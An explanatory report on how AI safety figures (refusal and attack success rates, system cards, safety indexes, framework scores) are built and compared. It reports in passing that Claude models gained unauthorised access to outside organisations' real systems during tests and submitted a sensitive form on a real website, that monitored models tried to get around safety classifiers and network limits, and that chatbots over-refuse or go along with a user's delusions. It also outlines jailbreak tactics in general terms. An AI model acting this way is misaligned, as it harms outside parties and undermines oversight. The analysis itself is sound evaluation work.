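# Comparing AI safety figures across deployments, developers and benchmarks

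## Who publishes safety figures for AI systems, and what the figures look like

AI developers, government institutes and independent testers publish figures about how safely AI systems behave, and readers use them to compare products or companies. Suppose a reader is told that testers spent 5,000 hours red teaming a chatbot (trying to make it misbehave), that it refused 98% of the harmful requests in a test, and that nobody has reported a serious incident. All three statements may be true, and each sounds like evidence that the chatbot is safe.

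None of them follows from another. The 5,000 hours measure effort, not how many weaknesses the testers found or how many the company fixed. The 98% depends on which requests the test contained, and a chatbot that refuses nearly every blunt request for help with fraud may still help a user who asks in stages. A chatbot may have no reported incidents because it is safe, because it has few users, or because nobody has looked for its failures. In July 2026, for example, the developer Anthropic reviewed the records of its cybersecurity tests after its competitor OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the review found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. A count of reported incidents made before that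 review would have left out all three.

A safety indicator is a published figure or grade that describes the safety of an AI system. Some indicators measure inputs, such as testing hours, while others measure outputs, such as refusals, or outcomes, such as incidents. Before comparing any two indicators, a reader has to establish what the testers did and exactly what they tested.

### The vocabulary of a safety test

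A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a scoring rule, that a tester can put to many models in the same way. An item might be a harmful request, such as asking a chatbot to write a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a benchmark with 400 items on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. A chatbot's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, so if it declines 392 of 400, its refusal rate is 98%.

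A grader judges whether each response counts as declining, and so whether it is a failure. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. Some graders are quite simple. For data it hosts from another benchmark, Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a program that looks for stock refusal phrases. Such a program could pass a response that opens with an apology and then supplies the scam message anyway.

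A chatbot that declined every request would score 100% on a refusal test, so testers often also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a system wrongly declines. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a benchmark pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. Refusal is also not always the right response to a risky prompt. A Business Standard article on Anthropic's testing advice gives the example of a person who expresses suicidal thoughts. A flat refusal scores well on a refusal test but may leave that person without the help they need. Partly for this reason, some developers report a harmless response rate, which also counts responses that steer the user somewhere safe as successes.

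In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and search for ways around the safeguards, changing their approach as they learn. If the chatbot refuses to write the scam message, a red teamer might present the request as a scene in a novel, or ask for the message one sentence at a time. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a taxonomy of safety tests from an industry body, benchmarks are meant to be repeatable and comparable across models, while red teaming is better at finding risks that nobody had thought of. Red teams usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the tester's attempts got the system to comply, as judged by a grader. If our chatbot complies with 60 of the 400 goals after repeated attempts, its attack success rate is 15%, even though its refusal rate on the first attempt is 98%.

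A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 includes red-teaming results from two contractors that attacked the same safeguards against cyber misuse. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, while 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Neither long testing nor a clean result is therefore enough to show that safeguards are effective.

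The last term, harness, means the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Without tools, our chatbot can only write the scam message. If the harness includes an email account, the chatbot can also send the message, and the tester can score whether it does.

### Model, system and deployment

A model is the trained program that responds to a prompt. A system is the model together with its safeguards, tools and instructions. Some of those instructions are usually in a system prompt, which is text that the company places before the user's words. A deployment is a system in use by particular people for particular tasks. People use one name, such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT", for all three, so a safety figure under that name may describe any of them.

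A model's failure rate can differ widely between settings, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 show. Anthropic put single harmful requests to the model in seven languages. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, and with no system prompt, 96.34% of responses gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, the share was 98.54%. The model therefore failed two and a half times as often through the API (3.66% against 1.46%). The system prompt is not the only difference, because the API figure pools runs with and without the model's extended "thinking", which is always on in claude.ai. The ranking of models also changed between settings, with Claude Sonnet 5 third on the API and first on claude.ai among the four models that Anthropic tested in both.

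Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time probes and offline monitoring it uses in production, so neither percentage, including the claude.ai figure, reflects all of the product's protections.

Safeguards can change which model answers. According to Anthropic's platform documentation, when Claude Fable 5 receives a query on certain sensitive topics, Claude Opus 5 responds instead. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. A failure rate for Fable 5 as customers use it therefore includes some responses from Opus 5. One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is the configuration for general use.

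Some tests deliberately leave out safeguards to find the most dangerous thing a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these tests of maximum capability from tests of the safeguards themselves, which a developer should repeat after adding a tool or building the model into a larger system. An alarming capability score may therefore come from a version of the model that no customer can use.

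A figure for a deployment has to come from actual use. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate applies to Anthropic's internal users and their tasks. A school that built a homework tutor on the same model would have other users, other tasks and perhaps other safeguards, so it could not use Anthropic's figures as its own. Its rates may be very different. In simulated multi-turn conversations testing child safety, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of cases on the API and 99% on claude.ai. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults and urges developers who build on the API to add comparable safeguards if minors may use their products.

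Safety is also harder to measure in a system than in a model, and harder still in several interacting agents. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who works on AI evaluation, says that each of these steps adds sources of variation, and she calls the result "a mess."

### Where the figures come from

Developers publish the most safety figures, mainly in system cards, which are also called model cards or model reports. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before deployment. A card contains many indicators of different kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate tests for jailbreaks (techniques that get around safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), false statements,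 mental health, and obedience to restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also covers biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and OpenAI's internal use of the models. The card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long and mostly reports tests that Anthropic ran itself.

A system card covers one release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and appear every three to six months, and shorter accounts of particular behaviour. One of these shorter accounts, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

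Model cards from different companies do not all report the same information. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, examined three of the more detailed cards, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies used a variant of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores from human experts.

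Government institutes are a smaller source. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before release, using access granted by the developers, and some of its findings are published in the developer's own card. It tested Claude Opus 5 by letting it attack simulated computer networks, which, according to the card, were small and had no active defenders. Institutes may also test a different version of a model from the one that is sold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that UK AISI worked on an early snapshot, a copy of a model from before its final version.

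Some private testers work with a developer before release. Their independence is limited in practice because the developer decides when they start and how long they have. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four. According to a voluntary standard for such work, 20 days or more are often necessary.

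Other testers publish rankings that anyone can consult, and these do not share a unit:

- Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.
- The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with attacks that unfold over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives success rates from about 8% to 88%.
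- The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimates costs to an attacker.
- MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* awards grades relative to other accessible models, with the warning that a good grade does not mean freedom from risk.
- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, so its marks do not belong to any model at all.

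Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use. The reports come largely from news coverage and include only harms that somebody noticed and made public.

### Who reads them, and for what comparison

Artificial Analysis says its index should help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index starts with harms that almost everybody condemns and, for now, leaves out matters that depend more on context, such as data privacy. A hospital worried mainly about leaks of patient records would therefore learn little about that risk from the ranking.

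Developers mostly compare a new model with the one before it, because they have to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so the figure for an older model in a new card can differ from the figure in that model's own card. Comparisons with a predecessor leave out other developers' models, and FAR.AI built its leaderboard to supply a common standard.

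Regulators want to know whether a developer has met a duty or a model has crossed a danger threshold, and whether companies that claim to have done enough mean the same thing by it. Amy Chang, who heads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that regulators and buyers should both ask how a model holds up against attackers who adapt and keep trying after the first refusal, as real ones do.

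Journalists and other outside readers want to see which developer is ahead and whether safety is getting better or worse, but they usually have to rely on documents that companies wrote for other purposes. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns system cards into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence for different models and spot gaps in the reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reviews one of OpenAI's system cards at length and finds it thin compared with Anthropic's. He wants every developer to run every test that any developer runs, partly so that readers can compare the results.

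## Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The testing hours, refusal rate and clean incident record of the chatbot in the opening example are three different kinds of indicator.

An input is what an organisation puts into safety, such as policies, staff, testing effort and safeguards. An output is what the AI system says or does, in a test or in real use. An outcome is what happens to people, property or institutions because of the system's outputs. For example, when a developer pays people to attack its chatbot, their hours are an input. If the chatbot writes a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing a bank password, the message is an output and the money the pensioner loses is an outcome.

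It usually helps to ask what an indicator counts. Things the organisation did are inputs, things the system did are outputs, and things that happened to people are outcomes.

### Structure, process and outcome in medicine

The distinction comes from the study of medical care. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian published "Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care", which sorted evidence about care into structure, process and outcome. According to Berwick and Fox (2016), it became its journal's most cited article.

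*Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, gives examples of structural, process and outcome measures. Structural measures describe a provider's capacity to give good care, such as the ratio of staff to patients. Process measures describe what the provider does for patients, such as the percentage of people with diabetes whose blood sugar it tested. Outcome measures describe the effect on patients' health, such as the share of patients who die as a result of surgery.

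The AI categories differ from the medical ones. In the medical scheme, a developer's safety staff would count as structure and its red teaming as process, but in the AI scheme both are inputs because both are the organisation's own work. The closest equivalent to treating a patient is a chatbot's answer to a user, which belongs in a separate category, outputs, because software produces it. Testers can also collect outputs with no user present, whereas a hospital's process figures come from care that real patients received. Medical outcomes concern the provider's own patients, but AI outcomes can include harm to people who never used the chatbot, such as the victims of a scam it wrote.

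Doctors also know more than AI developers about how their categories of measures connect. AHRQ explains that process measures typically reflect generally accepted recommendations for clinical practice. For example, doctors agree that people with diabetes should have their blood sugar tested. AI developers have no comparable agreement about how much red teaming is enough.

Berwick and Fox complain that later writers oversimplified Donabedian, citing a 2015 report that reduced his scheme to "inputs, processes, and outcomes". Donabedian offered the categories as a good way of thinking about quality and said that he had no solutions. Claims for the AI version should be just as modest, because it helps readers sort figures but cannot show whether any of them is accurate.

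### Leading and lagging indicators

Industrial safety also distinguishes between lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm after it has happened, such as injuries and lost working days. Leading indicators, such as overdue maintenance, completed inspections and near misses, are meant to give warning beforehand.

The terms "leading" and "lagging" sort indicators by time, whereas inputs, outputs and outcomes sort them by what they describe. Overdue maintenance reflects what a company does and a near miss may reflect how a machine behaves, yet both are leading indicators. For an AI developer, red-teaming hours and a refusal rate would both be leading indicators, although one measures effort and the other behaviour. The same figure can also be lagging for one purpose and leading for another. If fraudsters get the chatbot to write 300 scam messages in a month, the safeguards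 have already failed, but the developer can still use that count as an early warning of stolen money.

Calling a figure "leading" is also a prediction that it will change before the level of harm does. By contrast, someone can call red-teaming hours an input without believing that red teaming reduces harm.

### Sorting published indicators

The table sorts twelve indicators. Several come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

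| Published indicator | Kind | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that outside testers spent attacking Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards | Input | Effort, whatever the testers found |
| Grade for a company's safety framework | Input | Written commitments on catastrophic risk |
| Whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws | Input | An incentive that the company offers |
| Whether a company has run a human uplift trial | Input | A study of how far a model helps people to do harm |
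| Refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests | Output | Responses in a test |
| Score on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark | Output | Responses in a test |
| Success rate of Cisco's attacks over several turns | Output | Responses under attack |
| Share of monitored Opus 5 responses with an attempt at illegitimate access | Output | Actions in real use |
| Number of reports in the AI Incident Database | Outcome | Harm that somebody noticed and made public |
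| Wrongful-death claims against AI companies | Outcome | Deaths, with the cause in dispute |
| AI Safety Index indicator for major incidents and the company's response | Outcome and input | Harm, and what the company did about it |
| Overall grade in the AI Safety Index | Mostly input | A mixture of all three |

Publishers do not always use the words this way. The Future of Life Institute puts HELM Safety and three other benchmarks in a domain called "Current Harms", which it says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes". Benchmark scores are outputs, since a model can fail every item without harming anyone. One of the index's reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute accepts the point and says its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the harm.

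### Hard cases

Some indicators are harder to classify. Suppose a filter screens prompts before they reach the chatbot, and in a test it stops 90 of 100 requests for scam messages. The filter is an input, because the company built it. Its 90% block rate is an output, because stopping a request is something the system does. But the rate covers only one part of the system. If the chatbot refuses eight of the ten requests that get past the filter, the whole system fails on 2% of requests, even though the filter misses 10%.

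For its leaderboard, FAR.AI estimates how much money an attacker must spend to find a working attack. This figure is an output, not an input, because the spending is the attacker's and the amount describes how much pressure the system withstands.

Banned accounts are an input, since banning is something a company does. A company that bans 2,000 accounts this year after 1,000 last year may have had more abusers, caught a larger share of them or tightened its rules. A user banned by mistake may lose access to her work, which is an outcome, so wrongful bans need a separate count.

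A user complaint may report an output or an outcome. For example, "The chatbot wrote a threatening message" reports an output, while "I paid the man who sent it" reports an outcome. The number of complaints also depends on how easy the company makes it to complain, so the total has no clear meaning until somebody has read the complaints.

One event can also involve both an output and an outcome. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models' actions were outputs, and the access was an outcome for those organisations, even though it began in a test.

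### How the links between them can break

More testing leads to safer outputs only if the testers look where the failures are and the developer fixes what they find. Customers must also use the repaired version, and the repair must not introduce another weakness.

Suppose the chatbot's developer doubles its red teaming to 10,000 hours, but the testers spend the extra time on attacks they already know. The attack success rate may stay at 15%. If the developer instead uses more skilled testers, the rate may rise because they find attacks that would have worked all along. The system is then no worse, and the developer knows more about it. A test can also correctly detect a danger without changing what the developer does. In the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute says that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to its decisions about deployment.

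Inferring less harm from safer outputs requires further assumptions. A harmful response does damage only if it reaches somebody who will use it, works in practice, and adds something they could not easily have found elsewhere. Suppose a developer cuts its chatbot's failure rate on scam requests from 2% to 1%. Victims lose just as much if the fraudsters switch to another company's chatbot. They may lose more if the fraudsters stay and increase their requests from 100,000 to 300,000, because the chatbot would then produce 3,000 scam messages instead of 2,000.

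Harm can also come from responses that no test counts as failures. A chatbot that agrees with a lonely user's delusions for weeks may never give a reply that a grader would mark as harmful. The Future of Life Institute says standard benchmarks do not capture some harms, including AI-associated psychosis.

A human uplift trial tests part of this link directly. Researchers give one group of people access to a model, withhold it from another group, and compare how well the two perform a task that stands in for a harmful one. The result lies between an output and an outcome, because people have done something with the model's help but nobody has been harmed. Even Anthropic, the company with the best grades, does not run such trials routinely. In the previous edition of its index, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the lack of one in Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment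 as a deterioration.

### The case for each kind

One advantage of inputs is that an outsider can read a policy before the model it covers exists. The most important of these policies are safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from AI. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence of harm is a poor strategy for such risks. Aviation and nuclear power became safer as people learned from accidents, but some AI disasters could be irreversible. Inputs can also have legal force. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a developer that breaks its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

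Outputs are the easiest to measure repeatedly. A tester can send the same 400 requests to the chatbot before and after a repair, or to a competitor's model, and have the results within days. But the results cover only the requests in the test.

Inputs and outputs matter because of outcomes, but outcomes arrive late and have many causes. In medicine, AHRQ says, many of the factors behind outcomes are beyond a provider's control, though outcomes may seem to be the "gold standard". A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths, however good its surgeons. Statisticians use risk adjustment to correct for such differences, but AHRQ warns that the methods still need improvement to keep public comparisons from misleading people. AI developers sometimes do not know how their systems contributed to an outcome. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic's chief executive,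 Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know what part its system had played.

Evaluators can use more than one kind of measure. Commenting on Donabedian's work in 1989, Donald Berwick rejected a "single-minded focus on end results" and wanted measurement to follow how structure, process and outcome interact, as Berwick and Fox recall.

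### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Raw counts of inputs are hard to compare. An hour of red teaming by a specialist with full access to a model is different from an hour by a newcomer without that access. Policies are easier to compare because a grader can check every company's document against the same list.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, did this for the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They first released the study in December 2025. Their 65 criteria adapt risk-management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and fall into four dimensions:

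- Risk identification covers how a company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it would recognise that a model had exceeded that level.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they judged them to be. Each criterion has a checklist, on which a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers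 produced the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency between companies.

The risk-analysis criteria use two further terms. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model has become, usually its score on a capability test. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the protections work. For instance, a developer might write that once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks (the risk indicator), attacks on its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time (the control indicator). Writing this rule is an input, and both measurements are outputs. A control indicator can also be an input, such as a security certificate.

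The highest overall score was 34%, for Anthropic, and the lowest 8%, for Cohere.

| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

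The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that has copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and company A scored 75% on audits and 10% on having a risk officer, while company B scored 25% and 50%. The ceiling would be the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%, although neither company averages more than 42.5%. For the twelve real companies, the ceiling is 54%, three times their median score.

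Stelling and colleagues conclude that low scores may reflect what companies choose to adopt more than what is possible. The case is strongest for governance, where the ceiling is 55 points above the median and companies could copy the audits and risk committees that banks and nuclear plants have long had. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is only 39%, and the researchers suspect that good methods may not exist yet. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The study cannot establish whether one company could adopt all these practices together, or whether they would work there.

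Small differences in these scores mean little, because an earlier version of the same study gave Anthropic 35% and put the ceiling at 52%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since replaced with one that drops its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which placed third with 24%.

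### How the AI Safety Index builds its grades

The AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. Its latest edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute collects public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sends each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company in the domains they know. The institute converts the letter grades to points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

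Four of the 37 indicators are benchmark scores, and one records major incidents and the company's response. Nearly all the others concern what a company has written, built, disclosed, promised or supported, so the overall grade mostly measures inputs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from one such finding, that several leading companies had weakened earlier commitments to pause. Weaker commitments are a reason for concern, but they do not show that the companies' current models behave worse than earlier ones.

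The next table compares the overall scores in the two latest editions and shows which companies answered the survey.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | Neither time |
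| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Not in 2026 |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and fell from a C+ to a C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and kept its C. The comparison over time is also inexact because the institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain and the panel of experts changed.

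### How weights can reverse a ranking

An overall score depends on how much each part counts, so changing the weights can change which company ranks first. Suppose company A scores 80 for its written policies and 40 for its testing, while company B scores 50 and 60. If both parts count equally, A leads 60 to 55. If testing counts for 70% and policies for 30%, B leads 57 to 52.

Real rankings can change just as easily. In the framework study, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% when each dimension counts for a quarter of the score. OpenAI is stronger on risk identification and risk analysis, and Anthropic on treatment and governance. If identification and analysis counted for 35% each and the other two for 15% each, OpenAI would lead by 32% to 30%. Someone who thinks a company cannot treat a risk it has not identified might well prefer those weights.

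Some rankings are the same however the domains are weighted. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no weighting could put Meta ahead. Readers can check whether an overall ranking is robust by looking for a domain in which the lower-ranked company does better.

Stelling and colleagues publish their weights, so anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the result. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide which indicators matter most within a domain, and it keeps individual grades confidential. It weights the domains equally, however, so the four indicators on governance together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

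A grader's choice of what to count can affect scores even more than the weights. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in the framework study, but Google DeepMind is well ahead in the AI Safety Index and scores 20% to Meta's 5% in an older scorecard, AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their counting only explicit commitments in a framework, some of which are firmer in Meta's, while the other two assessments also credit things like safety research. Scores for the same company from different graders are not comparable, even when all are percentages.

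### Do the grades measure disclosure rather than practice?

Critics can object that such grades reward companies for publishing. A company that writes an impressive policy will score well even if it ignores the policy, and careful work will earn a bad score if the company says little about it.

Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the graders. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft. Stelling and colleagues record that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also lowered Google DeepMind's score after a new version of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate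 governance function", although the councils may have kept meeting as before.

A framework can also score well for a process that does not work. For example, a company earns credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the company with the best score was not among the five that led in capability. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

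The two editions of the AI Safety Index allow a rough test of the objection. If answering the survey largely determined the grades, scores should have changed most for the companies that started or stopped answering. Meta started and gained 0.22 points, and xAI stopped and lost 0.52. But DeepSeek, which never answered, lost 0.55, and Z.ai, which answered both times, lost 0.24. The top four companies also keep their order if the information-sharing domain is removed and they are ranked on their letter grades in the other five. So cooperation with the graders alone does not explain the ranking. Disclosure could still affect the grades more broadly, because in every domain the experts can grade only what they can see.

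Differences in national law also make companies harder to compare. Chinese companies are bound by rules on content labelling and incident reporting, among other things, so they may have less reason to publish voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation alongside the evidence. The experts can use it to interpret a missing document, but not to determine what the company does.

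Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document in public, so missing documentation is itself a fault. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but they consider that exposure part of the accountability frameworks should provide. They studied only frameworks, partly to be fair to small companies, which publish far less than large ones. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to put reputational pressure on companies, which can respond by disclosing more.

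This is a good answer for a regulator or journalist who wants to know what a company has committed to do. It is less useful to someone choosing a chatbot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells business buyers that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. Independent audits could close part of the gap by checking whether companies do what they have written. G42 has committed to annual external audits of its compliance. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether the procedures worked.

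## When two failure rates measure the same thing

Readers can learn little about how a company's systems behave from its grade, so they have to turn to failure rates. These are easy to misread because they all look like percentages of the same thing. Suppose our chatbot has an attack success rate of 15% and a competitor's has one of 5%. The competitor's chatbot may not be safer, because the two testers may have chosen different harmful goals, allowed a different number of tries per goal, or used different judges to decide whether a try had worked.

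In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft (2026) explain when such a comparison is sound. They reread several well-known studies of attacks on chatbots, repeated parts of them, and concluded that many published comparisons do not support the claims based on them. They write about attack success rates but say the same reasoning applies to other tests of AI behaviour. They exempt red teaming meant only to find examples of bad behaviour, since one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

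### From a measured rate to a claim about safety

The argument starts with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. A doctor who expects the new treatment to keep more of her own patients alive is making a further claim, because her patients were not in the trial. If she calls the treatment better, she is making another, because it may have serious side effects or cost too much.

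"The grader marked 60 of 400 goals as achieved" describes only the test. Few readers care about those 400 goals for their own sake. They want to know how the chatbot will respond to other attacks and whether it is safer than the alternative. Answering those questions requires going well beyond the test result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test.

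A reader who takes that step is treating the 15% as an estimate of something else. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a rate is meant to estimate its estimand. For our chatbot, the estimand might be the probability that an attacker with 50 tries gets help with a fraud picked at random from all those that attackers attempt. Anyone who compares two rates to decide which system is safer is therefore using them as evidence to compare two estimands.

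Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands must be worth comparing, in that the difference between their exact values must bear on which system is safer. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must measure its own estimand well. When both conditions hold, the comparison is meaningful.

A medical study would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would not help, because the study would just measure the wrong difference more precisely. The study would lack measurement validity if the hospital's records listed some dead patients as alive. Confidence intervals account for neither problem, because they allow only for sampling error, the chance variation in which patients or prompts ended up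 in the study.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking the same two questions about AI safety tests that students learn to ask about biology papers: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support?

### The three components of an estimand

To define an estimand for attacks on a chatbot, a tester has to specify three components:

- The success criteria define which responses count as harmful. They are an ideal, such as the verdict that experts would reach if they applied a company's policy carefully to every response. In an actual test, the grader stands in for them.
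- The distribution of harmful goals covers what attackers want and how common each goal is. The list of test prompts stands in for it.
- The conditions cover what the attacker has to work with, such as time, information and access to the model. For an agent (a model that acts through tools), they include the harness, because, as Anthropic tells engineers, a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together.

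The tester also needs a counting rule, which turns the results of individual tries into one verdict per goal. Two rates that differ in any of these respects usually have different estimands. If our chatbot's tester used fraud goals and the competitor's used requests for abusive messages, 15% and 5% would measure different kinds of failure.

A precise definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that rule without error, but the resulting rate would be worthless as a measure of safety.

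The same problem can affect two figures for a single system. A chatbot may fail on 30% of prompts about adult content and 10% of prompts about crime without being weaker on adult content. If nobody has matched the difficulty of the two lists, the adult-content prompts may be harder to handle correctly. If both lists were samples of what users really ask, the two rates would be comparable and would show how often the chatbot fails on each subject in practice.

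Giving two systems the same test does not always make their failure rates comparable. If a developer trains a new version of its chatbot on the test prompts, the new version may score better without being safer. Conversely, a tester who wants to compare toxic replies in English and French needs different prompts for each language, but the rates can still be comparable if both tests use the same definition of toxicity.

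### One try against many

An attack success rate is the share of goals achieved, not the share of individual attacks that work, and testers may try for a goal once or several hundred times. Many count a goal as achieved if at least one try works, so the rate rises with the number of tries even if the system doesn't change.

If a prompt has a probability p of producing a failure on each independent try, the probability of no failures in K tries is (1 − p)^K, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a prompt that fails 1% of the time, the probability of at least one failure in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

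| Chance of failure on one try | At least one failure in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack method succeeded on 89% of goals against a version of Meta's model Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established method, and concluded that the new method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were counted differently. For the new method, Huang's team collected 392 responses for each goal, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and counted the goal as achieved if the grader judged that response harmful. For the established method, they produced 500 successive versions of each attack but scored only one response, to the last version.

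The two rates therefore measure different things. The 89% is roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses is harmful, and the 31% is the share for which a single response is harmful. If all goals were equally vulnerable, a failure rate of only 0.6% per try would produce 89% over 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. A fairer comparison would score 392 of the established method's 500 versions, so that both methods had the same number of tries.

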